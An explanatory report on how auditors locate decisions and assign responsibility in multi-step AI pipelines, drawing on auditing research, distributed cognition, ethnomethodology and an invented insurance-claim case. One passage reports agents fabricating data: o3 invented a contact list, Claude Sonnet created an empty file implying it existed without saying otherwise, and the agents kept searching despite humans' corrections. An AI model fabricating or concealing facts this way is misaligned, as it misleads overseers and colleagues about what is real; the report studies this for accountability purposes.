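# Locating where a decision was made in multi-step AI pipelines

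## What it means to locate a decision in an AI pipeline

An AI pipeline is a sequence of language model calls, software tool calls and human actions that together produce one outcome, such as a refused loan, a published report or a deleted database. When the outcome is bad or disputed, an investigator usually wants to know where in the sequence the decision happened. That can mean several things, and in some pipelines the decision may not have happened at any single step.

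### Pipelines, agents and tool calls

The simplest step is a model call, in which a program sends text to a language model and gets text back. In a tool call, the model asks other software to do something, such as search, run code or delete a file. According to Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". The developer specifies which operations are available and what form their inputs take. The model outputs a structured request, a separate program carries out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation for the model to continue from. If the developer wrote the tool, the model receives its description and results but never its code. So even a single tool call, which looks like one act, is split between the model and other software. In a search, the model chooses to search and picks the terms, but the search software determines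 the results, and the model may have little to go on if they are wrong.

An agent is a language model that chooses and takes actions through tools, often over many steps. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) count a system as an agent only if it plans, acts, observes the result and repeats this loop. This matters for locating decisions because an agent picks its next step during the run. In a fixed workflow, a developer set the order of the steps beforehand, so some of the choices an investigator is looking for may have been made months before the run began.

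### Audits and the people who want answers

*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) traces auditing to checking the accounts of stewards who managed estates for others, and notes that Greek city states and Egyptian kingdoms already had state auditors. For AI systems, *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines auditing as reconstructing behaviour, checking policy and assigning responsibility from the available evidence. It distinguishes this from auditability, the property of a system that preserves enough trustworthy evidence for an audit.

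In one paper's opening example, an office agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. An auditor then has to establish what happened, whether it complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. The paper defines a full verdict as having five parts: the action, its context, a finding of compliance or violation, the responsible component or chain, and some guarantee of the record's integrity. The entry for responsibility has to cover both causation and accountability, because a search tool can cause an error but cannot be held accountable for it.

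It matters who an auditor works for. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct, and the forum can ask questions, pass judgment and possibly impose sanctions. The forum may include the people harmed, their lawyers, advocacy groups, journalists, elected officials and government agencies.

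People who ask where a decision was made want different things from the answer. Someone whose insurance claim failed mostly wants the refusal reversed, so they need to know whether a correct process would have approved the claim. The company operating the pipeline wants to know which component to repair. A regulator may care less about the one claim than about whether anyone was in charge of refusals, and a court may need to settle which party owes damages. Cranefield and Oren list remedies that roughly match these interests: correcting the error, paying compensation, sanctioning those responsible, and guaranteeing that the failure will not recur. They also describe three phases in calling someone to account, in which the account-giver supplies information, the two sides debate it, and the account-taker reaches a judgment. Good logs help with the information phase, but somebody still has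 to take part in the debate.

### Many hands

AI pipelines inherit the older problem of many hands. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described it in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing in 1996. In a passage that Cooper and colleagues quote, she observed that the most obvious and immediate causes of a mishap frequently "do not converge with its locus of decision making". She found many hands at four levels, which can all operate at once: companies where nobody is responsible for every development decision, separate teams building separate modules, programs that depend on other programs, and hardware that may be at fault along with the code. Machine learning adds to the problem because a company may build on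 a model that another company trained, and that model is itself the work of many hands. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, expect the same problem in large systems of agents. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe a system of this kind, in which one agent delegates a financial report, others find the filings, extract the figures and analyse the trend, and the first agent writes the report.

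Writers disagree about how far hierarchy solves this problem. According to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026), human organisations mitigate it through a chain of command, which determines who bears ultimate responsibility, but multi-agent systems have no equivalent. An orchestrating agent has nominal authority but limited visibility into its sub-agents' reasoning, while the sub-agents have operational control but lack the broader context. In 1980, Thompson was already sceptical that hierarchy solves the problem in human organisations, arguing that hierarchical and collective responsibility both distort the notion of responsibility. Both positions seem partly right, because an inquiry can use a chain of command to decide whom to summon without learning from it who brought about the outcome.

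### Cause, authority and answerability

Someone who asks where a decision happened may be asking which step caused the outcome, who had authority over it, or who must answer for it. These questions can have different answers for the same event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes moral responsibility as intertwined with causality, role, accountability and liability, so people understandably confuse the questions.

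Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies the standard test of causation to people in organisations: an act or omission is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Thompson adds that passing this test only makes an act one causal factor among many, and that citing one factor as *the* cause takes a further judgment, often about what we expect of people in that position. For example, an oil executive who neglected a duty may count as one of the most important causes of a disaster even if the workers on the rig contributed more to it. An investigator who names a single step as the cause has therefore usually relied on a norm as well as the evidence, whether or not they admit it.

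The other qualification concerns outcomes with more than one sufficient cause. If the outcome would have happened anyway, each participant can plead that someone else would have brought it about, and if everyone is excused on that ground, nobody is responsible. Thompson avoids this by counting an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. He also recommends describing the outcome more narrowly. For example, it may be impossible to find an individual who caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but possible to find one who caused the failure to take a usual safety precaution.

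Authority concerns who had the right to make the choice or stop it. Nian and colleagues point out that recent work on authenticated delegation addresses who may act, but that tracing who actually caused an outcome across a chain of agents remains a largely open problem. In one of their examples, Agent A delegates a task to Agent B, which uses a third party's software to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log shows B's call but not that A initiated the task, so an auditor with only that log would identify the executor but miss the source of the instruction.

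People can be answerable for an outcome they neither caused nor chose. Cooper and colleagues note that institutions sometimes designate someone as accountable because of their wealth, their capacity to give explanations, or their position in the hierarchy. Causing harm through faulty action is almost always enough to make a person answerable, but it isn't required. Software can cause an outcome without being answerable for it. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which plays a causal role but has no intentions, and Reid and colleagues add that deterrents such as dismissal or liability do not apply to agents. Cranefield and Oren want to build agents that can give and demand accounts themselves, but that is a research agenda, and for now a person or an organisation has to answer.

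### Causal and principal attribution

Reid and colleagues distinguish between causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused an outcome, and principal attribution, which identifies the human or organisation (the principal) that authorised the agent's action. They also treat the principal as the accountable party. Combining authority and accountability in this way is convenient within one well-run company, but less so where, as Cooper and colleagues describe, someone is held accountable because of their job title or wealth.

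Causal attribution can fail in three ways on their account:

- The record is incomplete or fragmented, so nobody can reconstruct the chain of events.
- The record is complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- There is no decisive step to find, because each action was reasonable taken alone and only their combination did the harm. They call this diffuse causation.

Reid and colleagues think diffuse causation can be attributed only to the participating agents together, and that better record-keeping would solve every other case. They are plainly right about missing records. Their view is harder to accept for cases where the decisive step is hard to identify, because they describe the record in those cases as already complete. The investigator lacks a way to read it, or an agreed meaning for "decisive". Most attribution research takes the decisive step to be the earliest one whose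 correction alone would have turned failure into success. Diffuse causation will seem less strange to readers who know the research on distributed cognition, which studies thinking as the work of people and artefacts together.

A real episode in the same framework illustrates the difficulty. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event together when one, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people and asked another, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a plausible name in the shared file system and did not point out that no list existed. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real, and all four agents searched for four days while humans repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. Reid and colleagues trace the drift both to o3's fabrication and to the shared file system, through which the belief spread. One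 could also make a case for Sonnet's empty file, so although the events are clear enough, there is room to disagree about which one to single out.

Principal attribution can fail when several people share the credentials an agent uses, when an agent serves several users and no one logs which user a task was for, or when the company's identity system doesn't connect agents to accountable owners. Reid and colleagues say that mature standards can already close these gaps. They also recommend deciding in advance which role will be accountable, so that accountability doesn't depend entirely on finding a decisive actor afterwards.

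Thompson reaches a similar conclusion from political theory. He proposes overseers with a standing duty to monitor an organisation's structure and to change it or recommend changes, so that if they neglect the duty "we will know whom to blame". He concedes the irony that this creates more hands, and that overseers need both an insider's knowledge and an outsider's independence, which conflict. Appointing someone in advance settles who must answer for a decision, but not what caused it. A claimant who wants a refusal reversed, or an engineer who wants to fix the fault, still needs to know the cause.

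### An invented insurance claim

The following case is fictional, but its setting is fairly ordinary. Reid and colleagues mention Allianz's Nemo, which assesses, verifies and resolves simple insurance claims within structured procedures. In the fictional case, a policyholder files a claim, and the insurer's pipeline refuses it in five steps.

1. A language model summarises the claim file and omits a date.
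2. A search tool returns a superseded policy clause.
3. A scoring model takes in the summary and the clause and gives a score of 0.80. A score of 0.60 or more means refusal.
4. A language model drafts the refusal.
5. An employee approves the refusal after 12 seconds. A careful reading would have caught the errors.

In an invented case, we can stipulate what the scoring model would have returned under other conditions, but a real investigator would have to find out.

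| Summary | Policy clause | Score | Result at the 0.60 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date omitted | Superseded | 0.80 | Refusal |
| Corrected | Superseded | 0.66 | Refusal |
| Date omitted | Corrected | 0.68 | Refusal |
| Corrected | Corrected | 0.54 | No refusal |

Either error alone is therefore enough to cause a refusal. No step involves a loop, so nothing in the run needs to be an agent in Reid and colleagues' sense, and any difficulty in the case does not come from the software's autonomy. The five steps also leave out an earlier choice by somebody at the insurer, before the claim arrived, to set the threshold at 0.60.

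## How teams produce outcomes that no member decided

Long before AI pipelines existed, researchers on distributed cognition studied human teams that reach results no member planned. They treat such a team and its tools as one system that can remember, calculate and correct errors. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins did much of the founding work aboard US Navy ships in the early 1980s. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he argued that anthropologists who define culture as what people know overlook such systems, which "may have interesting cognitive properties of their own".

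Hutchins (2010), in *Enaction, Imagination, and Insight*, observes that a system can have properties its parts lack, as an insect colony does, and infers that researchers should not fix their unit of analysis in advance. The individual is the right unit for some questions, but for others, looking only at individuals misses the interactions that would explain the result. An auditor who begins by listing what each participant did has already chosen the individual participant as the unit, which may be wrong if the harm came only from a combination of reasonable acts.

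### The navigation team that lost its gyrocompass

Hutchins was filming on the bridge of a large ship when the main gyrocompass failed as the ship entered a narrow channel. In those days navigators found their position on paper charts. They measured the direction, or bearing, of at least three landmarks, and a crew member called the plotter drew a line on the chart for each one. The ship had to be on every line, so ideally the three lines met at a point. In practice they formed a triangle, and a small triangle indicated an accurate position.

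With a working gyrocompass, the crew could read off each landmark's true bearing, its direction measured clockwise from true north. Without one, they could measure only the relative bearing, which is the angle from the ship's own heading, and had to work out the rest:

true bearing = relative bearing + compass heading + deviation + variation

The compass heading comes from the magnetic compass, which has two errors. Variation is the local difference between magnetic north and true north. Deviation comes from the ship's magnetism and changes with the ship's heading, so the crew posts a table of deviations near the compass.

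Suppose the magnetic compass reads 225 degrees (southwest), the variation is 14 degrees, and a landmark lies 241 degrees clockwise from the bow. Without deviation, 241 + 225 + 14 = 480, and subtracting a full circle of 360 gives a bearing of 120 degrees. If the deviation is 3 degrees, the correct bearing is 123. The 120 and the 3 come from Hutchins's recording, and the other figures are invented to fit them. For a landmark one nautical mile away, a 3-degree error shifts the plotted line by about 100 yards, which matters in a narrow channel.

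The crew left out deviation for 38 lines of position, or roughly a dozen triangles. Meanwhile they tried various ways of doing the sum, and a new division of labour emerged. Hutchins (1991), in *Organizing Work by Adaptation*, found that this division of cognitive labour was not designed by a planner beforehand or by the crew reflecting on their work. It arose as individuals adapted to what the task seemed to require of them at that moment. Conscious reflection did explain some other parts of the crew's response.

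This can happen partly because numbers can be added in any order, so two people can split the sum wherever they like. As long as the ship holds its heading, the compass heading, deviation and variation are the same for all three landmarks, and only the relative bearing differs. Adding the three shared terms once and then adding each relative bearing to that total takes five additions, instead of the nine needed to do the full sum for each landmark.

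A crew could arrive at the easier method without choosing it. In a simplified sequence, one man has a spare moment before the next bearing comes in, so he adds up the terms he already has and gives his colleague the total. The colleague now has less to do and starts to expect a total, which gives the first man a reason to prepare one the next time. After a few rounds, they have a stable arrangement that neither of them proposed.

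Hutchins concludes that "the organization itself" discovered the solution before any of the participants did, although they may have learned it afterwards. Even readers who doubt that an organisation can discover things can accept that the division of labour was in place before anyone could have described it, which is enough to make an investigator's job difficult. A perfect list of who added which numbers would contain the division of labour only as a pattern across many rounds, and no entry would show anyone adopting it. The investigator could identify the first round in which the pattern appears, but the man responsible for that round could truthfully say that he was just doing the next sum.

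The discovery of the missing deviation term, by contrast, can be traced to a particular person and time. The triangles had grown very large, and the plotter complained that he was trying to work out which line was off. He checked the lines and tested at least one possible source of error for each without finding the problem, which was that all three lacked the same term.

He then laid his plotting tool on the chart and swung it slightly clockwise from the first line, which made the triangle smaller. He did the same with the second. He recited the third landmark's bearing from memory, "one two zero", and began to set the tool to it. Then he breathed in sharply and stopped. He went to check the deviation table, came back saying "add three to everything", and replotted the lines, which now formed a small triangle.

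Hutchins proposes that the plotter's hands were still anticipating a small clockwise turn when he looked at the scale, and that this suggested a number slightly above 120. He labels this part of the account speculation. He also concedes that his earlier analysis, which followed only the calculations, failed to explain the discovery, because nothing in them indicated that the crew was getting closer to it. He is unsure whether to say "discovered" or "remembered", because the plotter was searching for something, but every navigator already knows about deviation.

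During one emergency, the team both corrected its formula and reorganised its work. The correction can be timed from a video to within about a second, but the reorganisation did not happen at any particular moment. A log of the bearings and sums would have shown when the team corrected the formula, but not why.

### Speeds in an airliner's cockpit

A ship's crew in an emergency is an unusual case, but *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* (Hutchins, 1995) describes a task that airline crews perform on practically every flight. Hutchins had flown as an observer on more than 100 flights, and he took the whole cockpit as his unit of analysis.

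An airliner slowing to land has to extend its slats and flaps, which change the shape of the wing so that it can fly safely at lower speeds. Each wing setting has a minimum safe speed that depends on the aircraft's weight. Below that speed the aircraft comes dangerously close to a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift. The crew also can't extend everything early, because high speeds put heavy loads on the flaps. They therefore need several numbers, each at the right time.

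On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, this is how they get them:

1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who isn't flying reads the aircraft's weight from a gauge. In Hutchins's illustration, it is 121,600 pounds.
2. That pilot opens a booklet of speed cards at the card for 122,000 pounds and posts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps retracted, 177 with only the slats extended, and so on down to a landing speed of 128 with the flaps at 40 degrees.
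3. The same pilot reads out the speeds, and the pilot flying reads them back. Both slide small markers, known as speed bugs, to the matching positions on their airspeed dials.
4. As the aircraft slows and the needle nears a marker, the pilot flying calls for the next wing setting and the other pilot moves the lever.

By the last step, neither pilot has to recall the number 227. Hutchins objects to the usual description of speed bugs as memory aids, because the pilots' memories have not improved. The markers replace recalling and comparing numbers with the simpler task of seeing whether a needle is close to a marker. He therefore says the cockpit system remembers the speeds. The pilots may remember them too, but he points out that nobody can know how well or for how long without further evidence.

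When one pilot calls for a setting and the other moves a lever, much of the timing comes from the choice of a card some time earlier. To an investigator who had only a list of what each pilot did, the timing would look like the caller's choice. Hutchins notes that the posted card preserves the earlier decision along with the speeds.

If the crew had opened the booklet at the wrong weight, both pilots would have set their markers accurately to the wrong speeds. The two dials and every later call would have agreed with the card. To find the error, someone would have to compare the weight on the card with the gauge. This is easy because the gauge is a few inches above the card, but a check that only compares the copies will miss the error. An investigator who finds five records in agreement should ask whether they all derive from the same one.

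Pilots in the cockpit also use a method that nobody designed. An orange marker shows the target speed for the final approach, and the pilot who isn't flying must call out any deviation of more than five knots. The base of the marker happens to be about ten knots wide on that part of the dial, so pilots can check whether the needle points at any part of it instead of subtracting. An engineer who wrote the specifications for the equivalent Boeing instrument told Hutchins that the specifications did not state the width of the base. The engineers wanted a marker that was easy to find and did not cover too much of the scale, and they had not anticipated its use as a ruler. Design documents would therefore not explain why pilots judge their speed this way.

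### Overhearing in a London Underground control room

In the cockpit, the important information passes through cards, dials and spoken calls. Christian Heath and Paul Luff (1992), in *Collaboration and Control*, observed and filmed the control room of London Underground's Bakerloo line, where much of the coordination happens without any message. A controller manages the train service, and an information assistant sitting nearby has the officially separate job of making announcements to passengers.

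In one of their examples, the controller radios a driver at Charing Cross and asks him to wait a couple of minutes because a gap has opened up behind his train. The assistant then tells passengers on the platforms about a gap in the southbound service. The controller never asked for an announcement. The assistant had overheard the call, could see the trains' positions on the same display, and knew what the change meant for passengers. Controllers also talked themselves through timetable changes loudly enough for colleagues to follow. They weren't addressing anyone, so colleagues could listen or carry on with their own work.

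A radio log would contain the call to the driver and an announcement log would contain the message to passengers, but nothing in either would connect the two. An investigator might conclude that the assistant had acted without instructions, or that somebody had given an unrecorded instruction. Both conclusions would be misleading, because the assistant was doing what a competent colleague does in that room. Matching times might suggest the connection, but to be confident of it, the investigator would have to know where people sat and what they could hear.

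This informality also occurs outside the Underground. According to AcaWiki's *The technology of team navigation*, a summary of an earlier study by Hutchins, the actual division of labour on the ship looked very little like the nominal one, and crew members often helped with each other's tasks. An organisation chart can therefore mislead an investigator about who did the work, even when everybody behaved well.

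### Is "decision" the right thing to look for?

Management researchers had a similar argument about companies. In 1990, *Organization Studies* published an exchange that opened with *Does Decision Get in the Way?* by Henry Mintzberg and Jim Waters. They took a decision to be a commitment to action, and argued that organisations often act without any commitment that a researcher can identify. They had set out to study strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, but came to think that they had been tracking actions. Actions leave traces, and researchers tend to assume that a decision lay behind each one.

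Mintzberg has also told a story about a European carmaker whose managers hired consultants to find out who in the company had decided to introduce a major new model. Somebody may have decided, but it is also possible that one person speculated about a design, another picked up the idea, and further small steps led to a new car without anyone having decided to introduce it.

Two researchers replied. Andrew Pettigrew, who had long studied strategic change in large companies, wanted to keep studying choices, but in context and as part of a longer process. Richard Butler defended research on decisions and put more of the blame on its misuse. He had a stake in the matter because he had worked on a project that traced 150 decisions in 30 organisations.

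Mintzberg and Waters seem right that no decision occurred in cases like the ship's division of labour. Their argument is much less persuasive when an organisation has to commit itself formally. In the invented insurance claim, the policyholder had no refusal until the insurer issued one, and it is reasonable to locate that commitment in the employee's approval. But the approval explains little about why the claim failed, because the score was already above a threshold that somebody had set before the claim arrived. The auditor can name a step if "decision" means commitment. If it means the choice that settled the outcome, there may be several candidates, and the employee's approval is not obviously the best one.

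### Responsibility in a distributed system

A team may calculate or remember as a system, but the philosopher Ronald Giere argued in *The Role of Agency in Distributed Cognitive Systems* (2006) that only its human members can be responsible for the result. He accepted that much of science is distributed cognition. The Hubble Space Telescope, for example, produces knowledge only through a large arrangement of instruments, computers and people. But he thought it a mistake to treat the whole arrangement as an agent, because our notion of an agent is bound up with intentions, consciousness and responsibility, which in his view only the people have.

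Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some groups are agents in their own right. Part of their case rests on a puzzle about voting, which Pettit has illustrated with workers who must choose whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. Each worker thinks they should give up the rise only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable.

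| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The workers unanimously keep the pay rise if they vote on the conclusion, but give it up if they vote on each reason and follow the results. A group that wants to be consistent in its reasons over time may have to adopt positions that its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that one can't always infer a group's attitudes from those of its members.

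They don't think this makes every group responsible for what it brings about. To be responsible, a group must face a choice that matters morally, be able to understand and judge the options, and have enough control to choose between them. An insurance company plausibly meets all three conditions. It can consider whether its refusals are fair, and it can change the threshold or stop the pipeline. The five-step pipeline, at least as described, doesn't meet all three, because nobody gave it the job of judging whether refusals are fair or the power to change how it makes them.

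Neither Giere nor List and Pettit therefore have a reason to hold the pipeline responsible merely because it processes information as a system, but they disagree about the insurer. On Giere's view, responsibility has to come back to people, such as whoever set the threshold and the employee who approved the refusal. List and Pettit worry that this can leave a shortfall of responsibility, because each person may have done too little, or known too little, to deserve much blame. Pettit's real example is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, but the later manslaughter prosecution of the company and several employees collapsed.

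One objection to blaming the group is that it lets individuals escape blame. List and Pettit reply that the group's responsibility adds to its members' responsibility and does not replace it. That is a fair answer in principle, but it doesn't tell an investigator how much effort to spend on finding the individuals. The dispute matters even less to someone trying to establish what caused a refusal, because a court could hold the insurer responsible without knowing whether the summary or the search tool contributed more.

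### How much carries over to AI pipelines

The role of shared artefacts is the part of the comparison with human teams that applies best to AI pipelines. In the insurance claim, the summary has the same role as the cockpit's speed card. The scoring model receives the summary but not the claim file, so the date missing from the summary is missing for every step that relies on it. An auditor who compares the refusal letter with the summary may find no discrepancy. The empty file that misled four AI agents about a contact list had much the same effect.

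Like the plotter looking for the bad line, an engineer looking for a single faulty step could fail to find one. Either error in the claim is enough for a refusal, so an engineer who tests one correction at a time would still see a refusal each time and could conclude that neither step was at fault. The cases differ slightly because the ship's lines shared one omission, while the pipeline has two separate errors.

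Unlike crew members, who can overhear a radio call at the next desk, agents in a pipeline usually learn from one another through messages, files or tool results, all of which can be saved as text. Hutchins thought that a cockpit was in some respects easier to study than a mind, because an observer can see many of its representations directly. This reasoning applies even more strongly to pipelines. An auditor with complete records could reconstruct everything that passed between the agents, which Heath and Luff could not have done from the Underground's logs. But the records show only what reached each step, not which parts of it affected what the step did.

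Pipelines also tend to lack the overlap that made the ship's crew robust. According to AcaWiki, navigators often work their way through different positions, so they understand each other's jobs, and they can see enough of each other's work to intervene. The scoring model in the claim receives only a summary and a clause, and nothing prompts it to retrieve the original file unless somebody has built in a check. A fixed workflow therefore follows its official division of labour far more closely than a real crew does, which makes it easier to trace but worse at catching its own mistakes.

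Unplanned divisions of labour seem possible among agents that choose their own next steps. If one agent begins to send partial results and another comes to rely on them, they could settle into a routine much as the navigators did. The auditor could then read every message without finding one in which an agent proposed the routine. A fixed workflow can't reorganise itself during a run, but the people around it can change their habits between runs. Perhaps the employee who approved the refusal in 12 seconds used to take five minutes, and sped up gradually as the queue grew and colleagues did the same. Nobody would have decided to stop reading the files, and the saved text of this claim would not show how the habit developed.

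## How working records are written and read

An investigator who was not present when a pipeline ran has to rely on its records. Researchers who watched people at work found that staff often had sensible reasons for keeping records that outsiders thought were poor, so gaps and odd entries are not necessarily signs of carelessness. Much of this research belongs to ethnomethodology, a school of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded to study the methods people use to make their actions understandable to one another.

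### Garfinkel's clinic files

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), Garfinkel describes trying to find out how a psychiatric outpatient clinic in Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. The clinic kept a folder on each applicant, but many folders lacked the facts he needed. He concluded that there were good organisational reasons for these "bad" records.

The clinic's records were sparse partly because staff had to spend time recording facts that nobody might ever want, and partly because of who would read them. Garfinkel contrasts the folders with a record of instalment payments, which anyone who knows the conventions can use to work out the state of the debt. The clinic's staff wrote for colleagues who already knew the clinic, its patients and one another, and who might one day have to show that the clinic had treated someone properly. A few suggestive notes were enough, since these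 readers could fit them together to answer whatever question came up.

Garfinkel's own research assistants had this problem when they coded the folders onto standard sheets. They interpreted entries using what they already assumed about how the clinic worked, even though the coding was supposed to show how it worked. Agreement between two coders wouldn't have solved the problem, because both could have made the same assumptions.

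Rawls (2008), in *Harold Garfinkel, Ethnomethodology and Workplace Studies*, goes further and argues that nobody can recover the details of how people work from their accounts of it. Workers have to get the job done and also produce acceptable records of it. These aims often conflict, so workers make the records complete only in the ways they need. Police statistics are one of her examples. If a department cracks down on a type of crime, its figures for that crime rise because of the police's own activity, whether or not more people are committing it. An insurer's count of refusals that employees overturned would have the same weakness, since it would partly measure how hard employees looked.

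Rawls's claim seems too strong for AI pipelines if taken literally, because a saved message can show exactly what one step sent to another. It is more convincing about entries that describe someone's judgement. If the employee in the invented insurance claim had added the note "reviewed, in line with policy", colleagues would have known the case was closed and an auditor would have known the employee had met a requirement, but neither would have known what the employee had read.

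### Doctors' two-line notes

In 1996, Heath and Luff published a study of British doctors' notes. The doctors preferred their old paper records to an expensive new computer system, even though the system could hold fuller ones. The subtitle of the later book version, *Documents and professional practice* (Heath and Luff, 2009), reverses Garfinkel's phrase to "'bad' organisational reasons for 'good' clinical records".

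As Rawls summarises the findings, a typical paper entry had two or three lines, giving the patient's complaint, the diagnosis and the treatment in that order. Doctors used this layout to pass on opinions they thought inappropriate to state in the official record. If a colleague had put the complaint in quotation marks, or had written a trivial treatment beneath a serious complaint, the next doctor understood not to take the complaint too seriously. A trivial treatment and a referral to a social worker, with no diagnosis, suggested that the patient was mentally unstable. The computer system removed this layout, so doctors learned less from its records even though they were more complete.

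Rawls sympathizes with the doctors, because care suffers when a patient sees someone new and the hints are missing. A patient might reasonably disagree, since it is hard to challenge an opinion that nobody has put into words. An auditor who copies every word of a record may still not preserve what its users understood by it. For example, someone who copied the paper notes into a spreadsheet, with one column for complaints and another for treatments, could easily lose the doctors' assessments without deleting anything.

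A medical judgement can also be spread over many entries. In *Cooperative Epistemic Work in Medical Practice*, Bansler, Havn and colleagues describe physicians' notes as an explanatory narrative of a patient's illness, to which each physician contributes. A diagnosis could develop over several entries in such a narrative without any one of them clearly being where somebody made it.

### Reasons that come after the outcome

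Garfinkel's 1967 book also includes a study of jurors, in which he argues that they did not fully understand what made a decision correct until they had made it. Once they had an outcome, they went back and worked out what had led to it, in terms that made it a proper verdict. Robert Schmidt's chapter on the study, in Bergmann and Meyer's *Ethnomethodologie reloaded* (2021), is titled "The Outcome Comes Before the Decision". Garfinkel suspected that in much everyday decision-making, people are likewise more concerned with giving an outcome a legitimate history than with choosing between options beforehand.

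The jurors' reasons may still have been good and sincere. A reason found afterwards can justify a verdict, but it is poor evidence of when the jury settled on that verdict or what changed jurors' minds.

The order of events in the insurance claim is similar. The scoring model has already put the claim above the threshold when a language model drafts the refusal, so the letter's reasons are written after the outcome they explain. The letter would probably quote the superseded policy clause, because a clause can be quoted. It could hardly mention the missing date, because the date never reached the model that drafted the letter. An investigator who relied on the letter would therefore probably blame the search tool and overlook the summary.

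### Plans and what people actually do

People also describe actions in advance, in plans and procedures, and investigators often use these documents as evidence of what happened. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman criticised this habit in her research at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. She submitted the research as a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley in 1984 and published it as a book in 1987, according to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013). She studied people using a large photocopier with a computerised help system, whose designers had assumed that people's actions reflect underlying plans.

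*Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985) begins with a contrast from earlier anthropologists. A European navigator charts a course and relates every move to it. A navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, starts with a destination and responds to the wind, waves, stars and currents as they come. He can point to the destination at any moment, but he cannot describe his course.

Suchman claims that all action is essentially like the Trukese navigator's, and that the European navigator merely has an account of it ready. People must leave their plans vague because they cannot foresee every circumstance. When they later use a plan to describe what they did, they leave out the improvisation and make it look as if they followed the plan. Plans therefore "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". She compares a plan to a map, which is useful because the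 traveller can also look at the terrain. An investigator who has only the map cannot tell how the traveller used it.

The insurer's written procedure might require an employee to review every refusal before it goes out. An investigator who relied on this accurate description of the official steps would conclude that a review took place, but would not learn that it lasted 12 seconds.

Suchman wrote about human action, and her argument applies less well to a fixed workflow, where code determines which step runs next. It applies better to the employee at the end of that workflow, and probably to an agent that lists its intended steps before it begins. The list may influence what the agent does, but an auditor would still need to compare it with the tool calls.

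### Finding a pattern that isn't there

Readers of records can also supply connections of their own. Elsewhere in *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman describes an experiment in which Garfinkel had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random.

The students nevertheless found coherent advice in them. One asked whether to come to school every night after supper to study, got a "no", and reported that the counsellor had advised against it. When an answer contradicted an earlier one, students assumed that the counsellor had learned more and changed his mind, or that he had some deeper purpose. Sometimes they reinterpreted the earlier answers. Suchman thinks this helps to explain the success of DOCTOR, Joseph Weizenbaum's early program that imitated a psychotherapist, because much of the apparent intelligence of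 its replies came from how users interpreted them.

Garfinkel's students easily found a coherent story in random answers, and someone reading a long transcript of AI agents working together could do something similar. The danger is smaller because the messages aren't random, but a transcript that makes sense as a story about one agent's mistake might make equal sense as a story about another's. Unlike the students, an auditor can check the story against other evidence, which is worth doing even when the story seems obvious.

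### The khipu problem

The Inca kept records on khipus, sets of knotted cords. Many khipus survive, but the officials who knew how to use them died long ago. In the early twentieth century, Leland Locke worked out that the knots on many khipus represent base-ten numbers, so scholars can often read a number even when they don't know what it counted.

Tallam (2026) warns in *The Khipu Problem* that an organisation using AI systems might save every prompt, tool result and approval but lose the people and routines that connected them. Years later, a court could have all the files but be unable to tell which ones belonged to the same action.

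Tallam proposes that organisations preserve "distributed cognitive episodes", which are bounded stretches of coordinated activity across models, tools and people that produce a consequential outcome. The paper represents an episode as e = ⟨i, q, a, b, s, ρ, o, T⟩. The table applies these eight parts to the insurance claim.

| Symbol | Part | What the insurer would need to preserve |
|---|---|---|
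| i | Episode identity | Which summary, search, score, draft and approval belong to this claim |
| q | Requester identity | Whom the pipeline was acting for |
| a | Authority path | Who gave the pipeline and the employee the power to refuse claims |
| b | Boundary regime | Which files and databases they were allowed to use |
| s | Evidential scope | Which evidence they used, ignored or could not reach |
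| ρ | Runtime lineage | Which versions of the models and rules ran |
| o | Outcome identity | That the refusal was final and not a draft |
| T | Trace set | The saved text, score and times |

The entry for evidential scope is the most useful of these for locating a decision. Tallam divides evidence into what the system used, what was available but unused, and what it could not access under the rules in force. Ordinary logs tend to record only the evidence a system retrieved.

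In the claim, the scoring model used the summary and the superseded clause. How to classify the original claim file depends on whether one looks at a single step or the whole episode. The scoring model never received the file, so the date in it was inaccessible at that step. Over the whole episode, the date was available but unused, because the summarising model had the file and a careful employee could have caught the omission. An auditor who looked only at the scoring model would think nothing had gone wrong.

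Tallam considers a record still readable for a particular reader if that reader can recover the first seven parts from the preserved material without relying on unwritten local knowledge. The same files could therefore be readable for the insurer's engineers but not for a court. Tallam wants designers to keep courts, regulators, customers and new staff in mind.

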